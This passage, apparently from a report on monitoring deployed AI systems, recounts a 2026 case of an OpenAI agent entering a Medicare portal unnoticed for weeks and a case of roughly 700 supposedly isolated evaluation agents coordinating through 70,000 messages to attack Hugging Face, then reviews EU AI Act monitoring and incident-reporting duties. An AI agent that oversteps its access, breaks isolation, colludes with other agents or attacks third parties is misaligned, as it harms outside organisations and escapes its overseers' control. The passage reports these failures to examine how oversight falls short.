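An agent can also cause harm unrelated to the quality of its answers. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. Nobody discovered this until August, at least 44 days later. Such a long delay suggests that either no monitor raised an alarm or nobody followed one up.

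The second case was discovered faster. Between July 11 and 13, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. On July 20, nine days after the attack began and four days after the disclosure, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and it moved to contain them, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

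The agents were taking part in an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills. METR, which tests AI models, later investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR could count the messages afterwards, so at least some records of them survived. The evaluation was set up to measure how well the agents did their task, and any monitoring of their other activity did not stop the attack in time.

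These records resemble the agent traces described earlier, but an engineer who studies a failed run already knows that it failed, whereas OpenAI first had to find out that anything had happened. Hugging Face's public disclosure gave OpenAI a date and a target to search for, which may explain why it traced this intrusion in days, while the Medicare access took weeks to discover.

In at least three of the four cases, the first clear warning came from independent researchers, users or the company under attack rather than from the operator's own monitoring. The cases show how long a serious fault can last at well-equipped organisations, but not how often monitoring fails in this way, because a fault that monitoring catches within minutes rarely leads to a public report. Participants in the workshops described by Rao and colleagues also said that companies have little incentive to report incidents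 at all.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act of 2024 legally requires some monitoring of high-risk systems. These systems must record events automatically while they run, and both their providers and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also have a plan for post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on how a system performs throughout its life. Organisations that use a system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions.

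These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that an amending law in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to track and report serious incidents.

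The Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy. This gives the user a baseline, but the supplier's figure may not hold locally, as happened with the sepsis model. The Act sets no general limit on false alarms or on how long a fault may go unnoticed. Providers must normally report a serious incident within 15 days, and sooner in the most serious cases. The reporting period starts on the day they or the user learn of the incident, so a provider whose monitoring takes six weeks to reveal it can still report it on time.
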